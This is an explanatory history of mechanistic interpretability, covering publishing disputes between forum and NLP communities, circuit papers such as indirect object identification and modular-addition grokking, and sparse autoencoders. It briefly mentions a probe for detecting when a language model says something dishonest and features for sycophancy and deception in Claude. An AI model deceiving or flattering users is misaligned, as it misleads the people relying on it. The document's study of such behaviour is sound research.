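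Several readers defended the forums. One who had moved from neuroscience said that comments on a post gave the benefits of peer review without the delay. Another estimated that, for some people and projects, preparing a conference paper would cut technical progress by half or more. Krueger's supporters replied that a paper mostly benefits other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. A mainstream machine learning researcher added that LessWrong posts were often harder to understand than academic articles, and knew others who had found the same.

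### The first submissions

Some authors had started submitting before these arguments. Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples, began as a forum post. Hobbhahn and Chan recall that it spread among academic interpretability researchers after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Nanda reported that arXiv's moderators rejected the post twice, the second time after it had a proper academic layout. Nanda and four co-authors, including Lawrence Chan, rewrote the work in academic language and submitted it for peer review, hoping to interest academics in the subject. ICLR published it in 2023.

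According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first conference papers presented as mechanistic interpretability appeared at that year's ICLR. Main tracks had accepted this kind of research earlier, under other names. In 2017, ICLR published a study that used probes to find what information sentence representations contain. NeurIPS published work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues on testing whether a network implements a simpler causal model in 2021, and the ROME paper, on locating and editing facts inside a language model, in 2022. In 2022 and 2023, people from the blogs and forums began publishing at these conferences too.

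Researchers submitted work to conferences mainly to reach an audience they could not reach through blogs. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that traditional academics usually do not count a blog post as research, however good it is. Krueger observed that machine learning researchers were taking safety much more seriously as AI improved, which made them a more promising audience.

Many of the reports that the new papers built on never went through conference review. They include Anthropic's mathematical framework of 2021, its induction heads report and *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, and *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, which prompted much of the later research on sparse autoencoders. Another group's paper on sparse autoencoders passed review at ICLR 2024, so reviewers examined the general method, but not Anthropic's own experiments. When a conference accepts a main-track paper that relies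 on one of these reports, the acceptance shows that reviewers found the new paper convincing, but it is much weaker evidence for the report.

### The community that was already there

NLP interpretability had followed a more conventional path. By 2016, its researchers were publishing analyses of how neural networks represent grammar. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the field's BlackboxNLP workshop was immediately one of the most popular at any ACL conference when it began in 2018. ACL added an interpretability track in 2020, a few months after *Zoom In* appeared.

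*From Insights to Actions* (2024) counts the papers in that track at ACL and EMNLP, another leading NLP conference. The number rose 78%, from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout the period. Khanbayov and Kurban counted only 13 mechanistic papers for 2023. The comparison is rough because the ACL track also covers research that does not look inside the model. Even so, interpretability of language models was established at NLP conferences years before mechanistic interpretability was established at mainstream machine learning conferences.

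This standing did not transfer easily to ICML and NeurIPS, where researchers tended to see language as an application and images as the core of machine learning. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited work from CVPR, the computer vision conference, as cited work from any ACL conference. Olah and colleagues also came from computer vision, where the study of circuits was new. When they turned to language models in 2021, other researchers in that field already had similar aims and methods.

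### The charge of reinvention

For a while the two groups barely noticed each other. Many NLP researchers did not know the forum community existed, and in popular guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the reading lists on language models started with work from 2021 or 2022. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper (2023) reported often hearing people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of concentrating on the existing literature. Once academics began reading the forum community's work, members of the older NLP community recognised their own methods in it.

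Probing is one example. NLP researchers had trained probes to extract linguistic information from activations since 2016, and had learned that the results can easily mislead. In some badly designed experiments, probes appeared to recover more information from random representations than from those of a trained network, so a probe's success means little without a suitable baseline. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Casper singled out a 2022 paper from the safety community on detecting when a language model says something dishonest. Its method, "contrast consistent search", trained a probe without labelled examples, but the paper did not discuss the probing literature, where others had already tried similar probes.

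Credit for activation patching is easier to settle. Nanda's guide credited the technique to ROME, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. One group, led by Geiger, had published at BlackboxNLP. A reader of Casper's post raised the related example of causal scrubbing, a procedure safety researchers had introduced for testing whether a hypothesis explains a network's behaviour. The researchers seemed to have engaged little with several papers by Geiger and colleagues on a closely related approach.

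Sparse autoencoders also had precedents in NLP, where researchers had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018. Casper made a similar complaint about superposition. A 2016 paper had already used that word for the way a word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) can combine several meanings. A larger literature, going back to 2012, studied how networks mix different properties across their neurons, under the name "entanglement". Casper accepted that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed earlier research much more thoroughly than Olah's articles of 2017 and 2020 had. But by then two groups were working on much the same problem under different names, which made it harder for each to find the other's results.

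These examples differ in strength. The 2020 papers used activation patching itself, so crediting a later paper was a mistake. A precedent for sparse coding shows that the general idea was old, but not whether the later experiments found anything new. Some of Casper's readers thought the accusation went too far. One objected to the word "reinventing" for the parallel Casper drew between circuit analysis and program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. Another said that reframing an old idea can be valuable in itself.

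A better defence is that the newcomers made discoveries with these methods. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, but Anthropic's induction heads report explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who broadly sympathise with the older community's complaints, write that these findings excited that community. They also note that the newcomers more often backed up their readings of attention patterns with causal tests, and that the circuits approach has since inspired NLP interpretability researchers. The charge of reinvention is therefore fair for many of the methods but much less so for the findings.

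### How far the communities have merged

The older community tried to bring the newcomers in. BlackboxNLP (2023) listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics and invited experts to a panel discussion. It received 66 submissions, less than half the number received by the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop seven months later. ACL's restrictive preprint policy, since changed, had put some authors off. But in November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe told a BlackboxNLP audience that mechanistic interpretability researchers still rarely attended that workshop or ACL conferences.

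The two groups have mixed more at machine learning conferences. Geiger helped organise that first workshop alongside Nanda and Chan. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a paper from the newer community ignored about five years of relevant research. A year later, he co-wrote a paper on circuit faithfulness that appeared at the ICML workshop.

Researchers have also become more willing to treat the two bodies of work as one subject. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately uses the label to include earlier and parallel research in NLP and computer vision. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, although it is older than the label. They believe the clash between the two communities eventually encouraged both to re-examine and combine their methods.

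Many authors also now post their work online as a first step towards peer review rather than as an alternative to it. For example, Sharkey and colleagues released their survey of open problems online in January 2025 and published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. The group included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, small safety organisations and universities such as Harvard and MIT.

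The convergence that Barez and colleagues describe in 2026 may not extend to ACL conferences. Mechanistic papers make up a large share of the explainability research there, but researchers who already published at ACL may have written most of them, so the share does not show that people from the forums have started publishing there.

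## What did the first accepted papers demonstrate?

The first main-track papers showed that researchers could trace a narrow behaviour to particular parts of a neural network and confirm the link by changing those parts. Five of them appeared at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They dealt with choosing between two names, adding numbers, recalling which city a landmark is in, playing a board game, and automating the search for circuits. Each used a task that a computer could score, tested its explanation by intervening in the network, reported numerical results, and released code or models. Reviewers could therefore check specific results even if they doubted that anyone could understand a neural network.

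### Choosing between two names

Most circuit research in early 2022 studied toy networks trained for the purpose. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They wanted to know how it continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left.

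A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is Mary's score minus John's. A positive difference means that the model gives Mary the higher probability. The average difference across 100,000 generated sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size means that Mary is about 35 times as probable as John. The model gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

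This measure ignores every word except the two names. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, since many other words could follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored GPT-2 small on whether it produced the exact name, and the model succeeded on 79.7% of sentences. Both figures are correct, but they describe different tasks, and the difference later mattered in peer review.

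To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. They paired each sentence with a comparison sentence that had the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name is repeated there, so the rule has no single answer. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the comparison sentence and save the output of one attention head.
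2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the logit difference between Mary and John changes.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of sentences and for every other head.

If the difference falls sharply, the head was supplying information the model needs for the task. But a head may affect the answer directly or by influencing heads in later layers, and the basic procedure cannot separate these effects. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a variant called path patching, which limits the replacement's effect to a chosen destination and blocks routes there through other attention heads. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

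Their first search found three heads near the end of the network that strongly favoured the right name, which they called name movers. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and appear to copy whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

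They next looked for what directs the name movers to Mary and not John, and found four heads in earlier layers. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four depend on still earlier heads, which detect that "John" has appeared before. The early heads mainly pass on where the first "John" is, not which name it is. Patching in activations from sentences with the names in different positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

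| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token (three classes) | 9 | Detect that "John" is repeated, and where |

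The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which were a surprise. The negative name movers work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes during training. The team discovered the backup name movers when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups had taken over the copying. Researchers who judge a component only by the effect of removing it may therefore conclude that an important component does nothing.

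### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 26 heads could perform the task on their own. They knocked out every other attention head by replacing its output with its average output over the comparison sentences. They used averages instead of zeros because later parts of the network may rely on a head's typical output, and zeros gave noisy results.

Which sentences are used for the average also matters. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers averaged over the IOI sentences themselves. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated, and heads that detect repetition seemed unimportant.

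With the attention heads outside the circuit knocked out, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. However, the researchers left on the model's other main components, the MLP (feed-forward) layers, which process the information at each position in the text separately. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first, the model could not do the task. The 87% therefore measures how well they chose the attention heads when the MLPs are still working.

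A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If a model has two separate circuits for a task and either is enough, a researcher who finds only one will still get a perfect faithfulness score. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both their circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did perform alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one whole class at a time. But the paper acknowledges that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a program searched for the most damaging combinations of heads. The gap there reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

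The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary parts. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The paper also describes a simpler baseline circuit, which left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. Its faithfulness score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. It was visibly less complete than the 26-head circuit on the two milder completeness tests and about equally bad on the hardest one. A high faithfulness score is therefore not enough to identify one circuit as the correct explanation. The 26-head circuit later scored much lower on a stricter test.

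The most persuasive evidence may be that the explanation correctly predicted a failure on sentences the researchers had not used to build it. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second "Mary" should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The model then wrongly ranked John above Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples by trial and error, and that they did not fully understand what the circuit does with them.

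### Addition on a circle

GPT-2 small does thousands of things besides IOI, so explaining it fully is very difficult. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer they had trained on a single task, adding whole numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as they would on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130.

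The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and OpenAI researchers had discovered it before Nanda began to study it.

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had learned. It places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. The angle for a number *a* is *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, called the frequency, that sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

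cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

A similar identity gives the sine of the sum. For every candidate answer *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113, both of which correspond to a whole number of turns around the circle.

One frequency is not enough to identify the right answer, because a wrong answer can score very close to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores that three candidate answers to 50 + 80 would get if all five counted equally. In the real network, their weights differ somewhat.

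| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 looks almost exactly as good as 17. The other frequencies rule it out.

This is a surprising way for a network to add, so the claim needed strong evidence. A formula using only these five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely follow simple formulas, each with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the network's loss (a measure of its error) by only 3%.

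They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt performance. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they removed from the MLP's activations the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. This explanation is much more complete than the IOI circuit, though the network is much simpler.

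### What the network learns before it shows

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could trace how the network had learned it. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy stays flat. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five important frequencies in the output and measured the network's performance. For the excluded loss, they removed those five frequencies and measured performance on the training examples, which showed how far the network could still rely on memorised answers.

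In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training examples and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, its ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the general method. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost the rest of its memorised solution. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a standard part of training that pushes weights towards zero. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it.

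The sudden jump in accuracy was therefore the end of a gradual process. This result interested people who worry that larger AI models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning. However, the two measures could not have given a warning here, because calculating them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. They still describe grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated the approach most completely. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

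Barez and colleagues recount that later researchers used the idea that a memorising circuit competes with a general one to predict two unfamiliar effects, and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising. In "semi-grokking", a network's accuracy jumps late in training, but only part of the way to full accuracy.

### Editing facts

Factual recall is closer to what people use language models for. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model reliably predicts "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues tried to find where in the network such facts are stored. They added random noise to the model's representation of the landmark's name, so that it no longer gave the right city. They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones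 brought the answer back. MLP layers in the middle of the network had a decisive effect, at the last token of the name. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

They tested this by changing the weights in one of those layers with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to the layer's weights. This changes the layer's output only to the extent that its input points in a particular direction, which the researchers choose to match the fact they want to edit.

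Suppose researchers edit a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The model should give that answer however the question is worded, and should recommend Paris restaurants when someone asks where to eat near the Space Needle, but it should not change the locations it gives for other landmarks. An edit that changed the answer to only one wording would be little more than a memorised reply. Meng and colleagues reported that their edits could generalise across wordings while staying specific to the subject. On a standard benchmark, their method, ROME, was about as effective as other editing methods.

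Editing a model's weights gave reviewers a practical result to judge as well as an explanation, but the two are easy to confuse. A successful edit shows that the weights in a layer can control the model's answer, but does not show that the model stores the fact there.

### Reading a game board

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether a model that only predicts the next item in a sequence can form an internal picture of what the sequence describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over their opponent's. The model's input was only the names of the squares, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board.

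The training games were mostly synthetic, made up of random legal moves, so the model had no strategy to learn. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports 23.8 million synthetic games and 132,588 championship games. Far more games are possible, so the model could not have learned to predict legal moves by memorising them all.

Li and colleagues trained probes that read the state of the board from the model's activations. A probe alone could not show that the model used this information, so they added a causal test, which the forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains clearly. They took a position from a game and searched for a change to the activations that would make the probes read a slightly different board. When they ran the model with that change, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even where they were illegal in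 the real game.

This test is the main reason to believe that the model uses an internal board and does not merely contain information about one. It also made the released model useful to other researchers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used the model's weights and found a simpler description of the same board. The model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe can read this off. Othello has fixed rules and a board of 64 squares, so the result shows that a sequence model can learn to represent a board, but it does not show that chatbots represent the world in a similar way.

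### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that several teams had followed the same routine. The teams chose a behaviour, with a dataset and a metric to measure it, divided the network into components, and patched activations to find which components mattered and how they were connected. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC.

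ACDC starts with the network's full set of connections and uses activation patching to test them one by one. If patching a connection barely changes the output, the algorithm deletes that connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had identified all 68. It also recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. This is good evidence that the algorithm can replace some of the manual work. However, the test assumes that the human answer is correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that both share. ACDC also finds only the connections, so people still have to work out what each component does.

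Other researchers soon built on it. *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), a set of notes for a university course, presents it alongside attribution patching, a faster alternative from the same year. *MechRL* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that these algorithms start from scratch for every new behaviour. An AI agent trained to remove connections across twelve behaviours then found circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search.

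### How the conferences judged them

At least two of the five papers received a distinction beyond acceptance. ICLR's 2023 programme lists the modular addition paper by Nanda and colleagues as an in-person oral presentation and a "top 25%" paper. Paper Copilot, which calls this category a spotlight, counts 280 such papers among 4,955 submissions, or 5.7%, and another 91 that ranked higher. Later that year, NeurIPS made the ACDC paper by Conmy and colleagues a spotlight. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2023 statistics* list 378 spotlights among 12,345 submissions, or 3.1%, and a further 67 orals.

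These distinctions reflect more than reviewers' scores, so they are not a precise ranking. At ICLR 2023, "top 25%" papers averaged 7.2 and ordinary posters 6.4, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Some posters averaged as much as 8.5, and some "top 25%" papers only 5.5. The conference also rejected at least one paper that averaged 7.2 and accepted one that averaged 4.

A bounded task, a causal test, clear numbers and released code plausibly got these five papers accepted, since each makes a paper easier to review. But a fair test would also need to include rejected papers, some of which probably had the same features.

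These features also have a drawback. Researchers who want a clear result choose behaviours they expect to be able to explain. Wang and colleagues picked IOI largely because it follows a crisp rule, and they recognised that this made it unrepresentative of what language models do. Much of a model's behaviour may come from many overlapping rules of thumb, which would be harder to isolate as a circuit. The models were also small. GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, and in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the team found signs of more complicated behaviour. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures applied to only one task.

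Peer review at ICLR improved the IOI paper. The submission described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but one critical reviewer noticed that the experiments measured only whether the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The authors corrected the definition.

The same reviewer questioned the use of an average logit difference to measure faithfulness, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the full model has logit differences of 2 and 5 on two sentences and the circuit has 5 and 2, both average 3.5, so the circuit appears perfectly faithful even though it is off by 3 each time. The IOI circuit does much worse if researchers measure the gap on each sentence and then average the gaps. An average logit difference is still defensible for explaining why the model generally succeeds, if the variation between sentences is mostly noise, but it is a poor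 choice for understanding the model's mistakes.

Reviewers of *Interpretability in the Wild* were mainly concerned about overstated claims and too little discussion of limitations, and the conference asked the authors to address both. One researcher who helped them reply thought better of academic peer review afterward. The abstract differs between versions. The listing for the paper's earlier appearance at a NeurIPS workshop and ICLR's own listing both describe 28 attention heads and a task that "requires logical reasoning". The full paper's abstract gives 26 heads, leaves out the logical reasoning, and adds that the tests "point to remaining gaps in our understanding".

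## Why did sparse autoencoders attract so many papers and citations?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave interpretability researchers a problem that many people could work on at once. Researchers had previously traced circuits by hand, and each circuit explained only one behaviour. An SAE is an ordinary neural network, so a student could train one on a small language model, compare its scores with published ones, and read the features it had found. The scores made progress easy to report, but they are only loosely connected to whether an SAE explains anything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviewed 138 studies of the method in language research alone.

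### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are meant to undo superposition, which would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. In one small language model, for example, Anthropic's researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But if each feature has its own direction, the activations are a sum of a few directions, and it may be possible to recover the directions from many such sums.

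Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscientists who proposed that the brain represents information with a few active signals at a time, and to engineers who wanted to write a signal as a sum of a few standard ones. Older algorithms usually run a separate search for every input, which is too slow for the billions of activations a language model produces. An SAE instead learns a single formula that it can apply to any input.

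It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations **x** into a longer list of feature values **f**, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

**f** = ReLU(*E***x** + **b**)

**x̂** = *D***f** + **c**

*E* and *D* are grids of weights, and **b** and **c** are lists of constants. Training sets all four. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. ReLU ensures that a feature is either absent or present by some positive amount. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

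Loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute feature values multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of *D* at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the columns very long, without using fewer features.

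The three arrows from the earlier superposition example, which cancel out when added in equal amounts, show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose only A is present, so the activations are (1, 0), and λ is 0.2.

| Values for A, B, C | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

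The first two rows both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but only the second is the right explanation, and it has the lower penalty. However, the third row has an even lower loss. It identifies the right feature but gives it too small a value, because reducing the value slightly lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and they developed several later designs mainly to remove it.

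### The two standard measures

L0 is the average number of features active at once. It is 1 in the last two rows above and 3 in the first. A low L0 means a person has only a few features to examine for each token.

Loss recovered measures how well the rebuilt activations preserve what the language model uses to predict text. Researchers run the model on the same text three times and record its loss, meaning its error in predicting the next token. Suppose the loss is 3.0 when the model runs normally, 8.0 when the researchers set the layer's activations to zero, and 3.25 when they replace them with the SAE's reconstruction. Zeroing the layer adds 5.0 to the loss and the SAE adds 0.25, so the SAE recovers 4.75 of 5.0, or 95%.

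That percentage depends a lot on how much zeroing the activations raises the loss. If the researchers instead replaced the activations with their average, and the loss rose only to 4.0, the same SAE would recover 75%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues objected to the measure for this reason in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

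A good score on both measures doesn't guarantee useful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could achieve perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1 by giving every possible set of activations its own direction, even though those directions would explain nothing.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

The idea of using SAEs to address superposition appeared on forums before it reached a conference. GreaterWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* dates an interim report on the idea to 13 December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*. Two fuller accounts followed within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023.

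The first, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came from a small group outside the large AI companies. The group trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million weights. They compared the features with single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE features scored highest overall on an automatic measure of interpretability, but their advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, although the researchers had run it on much less data because it was slow. In the final layer, the SAE showed minimal improvement.

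"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" tested its features on the indirect object task. The researchers ran the model on a sentence about one person, replaced some of its feature values with those from a sentence about another, and checked how closely the output matched the model's output on the second sentence. They needed to replace fewer SAE features than principal components to get the same effect. This gave the paper a causal test on a behaviour that reviewers already knew.

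Anthropic gave the second account in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The team had first hoped to avoid superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at once. This didn't work, and they explain why with an example in which a model uses a single neuron, which can only be on or off, to help predict which of four equally common tokens comes next. If the neuron turns on only for the first token, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it turns on for either of the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two tokens, even though nothing is in superposition.

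"Towards Monosemanticity" trained an ordinary model and then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to decompose its activations. The model had one layer of 512 neurons, and the paper trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion sets of its activations. It focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a nearly identical feature.

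This is strong evidence about one feature. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, which made the claim easy to check. They acknowledged that they could not test most features this way. The feature also did not fit its label exactly, since it did not respond to the Arabic prefix meaning "the", which activated a different feature.

A one-layer model is much simpler than a useful chatbot, and many researchers doubted that the method would work on larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) addressed this doubt in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some features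 represented the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, sycophancy and deception. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to pictures, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The researchers could also steer the model by changing a feature's value.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's real computations. They also reported that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Because Claude was a commercial secret, they withheld its size and left the units off some graphs, so outsiders could not repeat the work.

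OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 appeared about two weeks later. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the features were dead, so the dictionary had more working features than Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million. The researchers reduced the number of dead features partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and partly by training dead features to account for what the active ones had missed.

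| Work | First released | Model studied | Features in the main SAEs | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Pythia-70M and 410M | About 1,000 in the main comparison | ICLR 2024 |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | One-layer transformer | 4,096 | Company website |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | Company website |
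| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | ICLR 2025 |

Conference reviewers therefore examined the Pythia and GPT-4 papers but neither of Anthropic's reports.

### Labelling features automatically

Nobody can read 34 million features, or even 4,096, with much care. Researchers needed a way to label them by machine, and OpenAI had published one in 2023 for labelling neurons. It has three steps:

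1. Collect passages on which the feature is active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
2. Give a language model only the description and some other passages, and ask it to predict how active the feature will be on each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means that the description is useless for prediction.

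Cunningham and colleagues published results for the first five features in one of their dictionaries, a fairer sample than hand-picked examples.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
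| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The second description is worse than no description. The fourth has the highest score of the five, yet it covers at least two unrelated things, which is the problem SAEs were supposed to solve. The score measures how well a description predicts a feature, so a feature with two meanings can score well if its description mentions both.

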